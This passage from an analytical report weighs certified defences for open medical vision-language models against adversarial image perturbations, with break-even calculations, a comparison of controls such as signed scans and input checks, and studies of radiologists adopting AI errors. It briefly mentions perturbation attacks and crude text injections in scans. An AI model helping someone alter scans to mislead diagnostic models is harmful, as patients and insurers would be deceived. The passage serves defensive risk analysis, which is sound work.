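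The argument that attackers lack access to the model is weaker for Med-VLMs, since anyone can download MedGemma's weights. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) advises most companies against robust models, but makes an exception for products that attackers can take apart on their own computers. An open medical model fits that exception. The paper also argues that an intruder could change a patient's record more easily than a scan. That is true, but a claimant may control only the scan.

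### How many images would attackers have to alter?

A simple calculation shows when a larger radius pays. Let L be the clean accuracy that the hospital gives up, and G the accuracy that it gains on attacked images. If all errors cost the same, the two settings break even when the share of attacked images, p, satisfies

L(1 − p) = Gp, so p = L / (L + G)

In Hussein and colleagues' colon-tissue results, moving from the radius 0.25 setting to the radius 1.5 setting lowers clean accuracy from 82.0% to 54.0% and gives a certified accuracy of 45.6%. If every attack is too large for the first setting but within the second one's radius, and the first setting fails on every attacked image, the loss on clean images (L) is 28.0 points and the guaranteed gain on attacked images (G) is 45.6 points. The gain offsets the loss when the share of images attacked (p) is 38%, or 76 images a day in a department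 that analyses 200.

The 45.6% comes from refitted tokens, which have no valid proof. The table repeats the calculation with fixed tokens, and for a smaller radius:

| Tokens | Larger radius | Clean accuracy given up | Certified accuracy at that radius | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted (no valid proof) | 0.75 | 5.4 points | 73.2% | 7% |
| Refitted (no valid proof) | 1.5 | 28.0 points | 45.6% | 38% |
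| Fixed | 0.75 | 5.6 points | 35.6% | 14% |
| Fixed | 1.5 | 30.8 points | 17.6% | 64% |

It is pessimistic to assume that the more accurate setting fails on every attacked image. If it still classified 41% of them correctly, half its usual rate, the break-even share of attacked images would rise from 38% to 86%. If it classified more than 45.6% correctly, the larger radius would never be the better choice on these figures.

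Certified accuracy is a minimum, so the other setting might be more than 45.6% accurate under attack. Even if its accuracy stayed at 54% under attack, the break-even share would fall only to 34%. Raff and colleagues make this more generous assumption. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

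If all attacks are smaller than 0.25, the more accurate setting already certifies 81.0% of images, and choosing the larger radius only reduces accuracy. If they exceed 1.5, neither setting guarantees anything. The 38% therefore includes only attacks between the two settings' radii.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for two empirical defences against L∞ attacks. One was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the other was never the best choice.

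### Unequal costs

If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share falls from 38% to 5.8%. At a hundred times, it falls to 0.6%. Such ratios make sense for fraud, where an attacker can pick the most valuable claims. They are harder to defend for a missed cancer, because the patient suffers the same harm whether an attacker or the added noise caused the error.

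Missed disease does usually cost more than a false alarm, but this helps the larger radius less than one might expect, because smoothing can itself cause misses. Suppose 10 of every 100 images show disease, and attackers only try to hide it. The table uses the refitted figures for radii 0.25 and 1.5, and gives the share of diseased images that attackers would have to alter before the larger radius paid:

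| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | If noise causes misses and false alarms at equal rates | If noise causes only false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Never pays | Never pays |
| 5 times | Never pays | Never pays |
| 20 times | 55% | 28% |
| 100 times | 41% | 5.5% |

In the middle column, the share is at least 38%, however serious a miss is. A manufacturer that wants to justify smoothing should therefore set its decision threshold so that the added noise mainly causes false alarms, and should report false alarms and misses separately.

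### Sending uncertified cases to a person

The case for a guarantee changes most when the software doesn't have to answer every time. Suppose a pathologist reads every colon patch that the classifier with fixed tokens can't certify at radius 0.25. If none of the wrong answers is certified, the pathologist reads 32.4% of patches and the software makes no mistakes on the rest. If all the wrong answers are certified, the pathologist reads only 13.6% of patches, and every wrong answer goes unreviewed.

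Under this arrangement, an attacker whose changes stay within the radius can do little more than send extra patches to the pathologist.

An undefended system can also refer low-confidence cases, so the fair comparison is with one that does. Suppose the certified system refers 30 more patches in every 100 than that system, and both make equally few mistakes on clean patches. If a successful attack is as bad as 100 extra readings, the certificate is worthwhile once attackers alter more than 0.3% of patches, or about four a week in a department that handles 200 a day. If an attack is only as bad as ten extra readings, the threshold rises to 3%.

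These thresholds are far below 38%, but reaching them would still take regular attacks, and no source reports even one on a diagnostic model. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, which would let a hospital estimate the maximum attack rate. If 300 randomly chosen scans show no tampering, the hospital can be 95% confident that attackers are altering fewer than 1% of scans. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% takes about 1,000 scans. Because small perturbations are invisible, the auditors would have to compare each file with the scanner's original.

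### What other controls stop and cost

A digital signature lets the scanner mark a file with a secret key, so that other software can detect any later change. Raff and colleagues propose signing training images together with their labels to prevent tampering, and the same method works for patients' scans. A signature detects a forged tumour as easily as a tiny perturbation, and doesn't affect the model's accuracy. The software has to check the signature before it resizes or compresses the image, since those steps also change the file. Signatures don't help if a scan comes from a clinic that doesn't sign its files, or if the attacker controls the scanner.

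Access control, such as logins, query limits and hidden scores, does little against perturbations that an attacker prepares on a downloaded copy of the model. Raff and colleagues also suggest regular retraining, because an attack on the old model may fail on the new one. But every retraining voids existing certificates, so a hospital has to weigh the protection from retraining against the protection from certificates.

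Input checks are meant to detect altered images. According to Gilmer and colleagues, a defender can learn to detect any fixed method of attack from examples, but loses this advantage once attackers know about the check and adapt to it. A check for visible text in a scan is still worthwhile because it is inexpensive and blocks crude injections.

| Control | Stops | Does not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
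| Signed image files | Any change made after signing | False clinical text, unsigned outside scans, a compromised scanner | Managing keys at every site |
| Access control | Many intruders and repeated queries | Insiders and attacks prepared on a downloaded model | Extra steps for staff |
| Adversarial training | Many small perturbations, without proof | Large changes and some new attacks | More training, and about three points of clean accuracy in *SafeMed-R1* |
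| Input checks | Visible text and known attacks | Attacks designed to pass the check | Wrongly rejected scans |
| Human reader | Errors that the reader notices | Errors that the reader accepts from the AI | The reader's time |
| Certificate | Every image change within the radius | Larger changes and false clinical text | Clean accuracy, referrals and thousands of model runs |

If all of a hospital's scans come from its own scanners, signing them is a better use of resources than certifying them. Certificates are most useful when scans arrive from outside and the hospital can't verify their origin. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that running a compute-intensive certificate on every input is wasteful because most inputs are clean. A hospital could reduce the waste by certifying only unsigned scans.

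### How readers respond to wrong AI output

A human reader is the usual safeguard, but readers often adopt the AI's mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study from July 2026 in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases slightly less. These findings come from only 14 cases.

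*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
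|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A real tool that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust. However, a targeted attack could create a similar situation by making a normally reliable tool fail on one chosen patient.

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. In the July 2026 study, readers cleared 39% of healthy cases when the tool had raised a false alarm, up from 21% when they read alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms reduced the share of these scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found that readers followed the AI in 70%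 of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. The 76% figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that readers rejected 30% of the false alarms.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* is more reassuring, because at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. But this count leaves out every case in which most of the radiologists accepted an AI error. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* found that AI support changed 128 of 500 diagnoses from brain MRI findings, 104 of them for the better. Removing the AI would therefore also harm patients.

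A second reader may not correct the first reader's errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI and the radiologists were about equally sensitive as first readers (83.6% and 84.3%). After a second reader made the final decision, sensitivity was 85.2% if the AI had read first and 90.7% if a radiologist had. The second reading apparently improved sensitivity less after an AI than after a radiologist.

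Explanations from the model don't solve the problem either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the model also gave explanations, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

AI draft reports save time, which gives readers a reason to rely on them. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot with three readers, drafts cut the average reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, even though half of them contained planted errors. HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025) covers a study of drafts in clinical use that also found reporting was faster and quality was maintained. The drafts can be nearly as good as a radiologist's reports. *Effectiveness, Safety,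 and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists'.

Trust also grows with use. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes five radiologists who approved more drafts without changes as a study went on. This is reasonable if the drafts are good, but it lowers the chance that anyone will catch a rare altered scan.

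None of these studies used attacked images. A small perturbation leaves the tumour visible, so a careful radiologist could still find it. But the readers who overlooked the cancers that the AI had missed could have found those too.

Human review doesn't necessarily change the break-even share. If readers correct 39% of the model's misses, whatever their cause, the harm from added noise and the benefit of a larger radius shrink by the same proportion. The hospital still pays the full cost of computing the certificates, but they prevent less harm.

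### Which uses justify a certificate?

Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans, but they still read all of them. An attack can therefore delay a diagnosis but can't prevent it, unless the low priority misleads the radiologist. A maximum waiting time limits the harm with almost no downside. For emergencies such as bleeding in the brain, the software can also flag a scan even if it classifies only a small share of the noisy copies as urgent. This makes an urgent case harder to hide, and the extra false alarms are tolerable in triage.

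For drafts that a radiologist reviews, a certificate is rarely justified today. A generative model might have to write 10,000 drafts per scan, and the certificate would cover only selected findings. Digitally signing image files protects the whole image with much less computation. Hospitals also have good reason to test whether their radiologists notice planted errors, since the mammography studies suggest that many would not.

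The case for a provable guarantee is strongest when nobody reviews the software's reports. If the software wrongly calls a scan normal, nobody corrects the error and the search for disease ends. A hospital could let the software report only scans with a certified "normal" result and send all others to a radiologist. For a classifier as fast as PromptSmooth, certifying 200 scans would take about six minutes, so accuracy and the number of referrals matter more than computing time.

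The main obstacle to letting models report X-rays on their own is that the models are too weak. With fixed tokens, MedCLIP's certified accuracy on chest X-rays was barely better than always giving the same answer, even at a radius of 0.1. A model that weak should not report X-rays on its own, even with a certificate.
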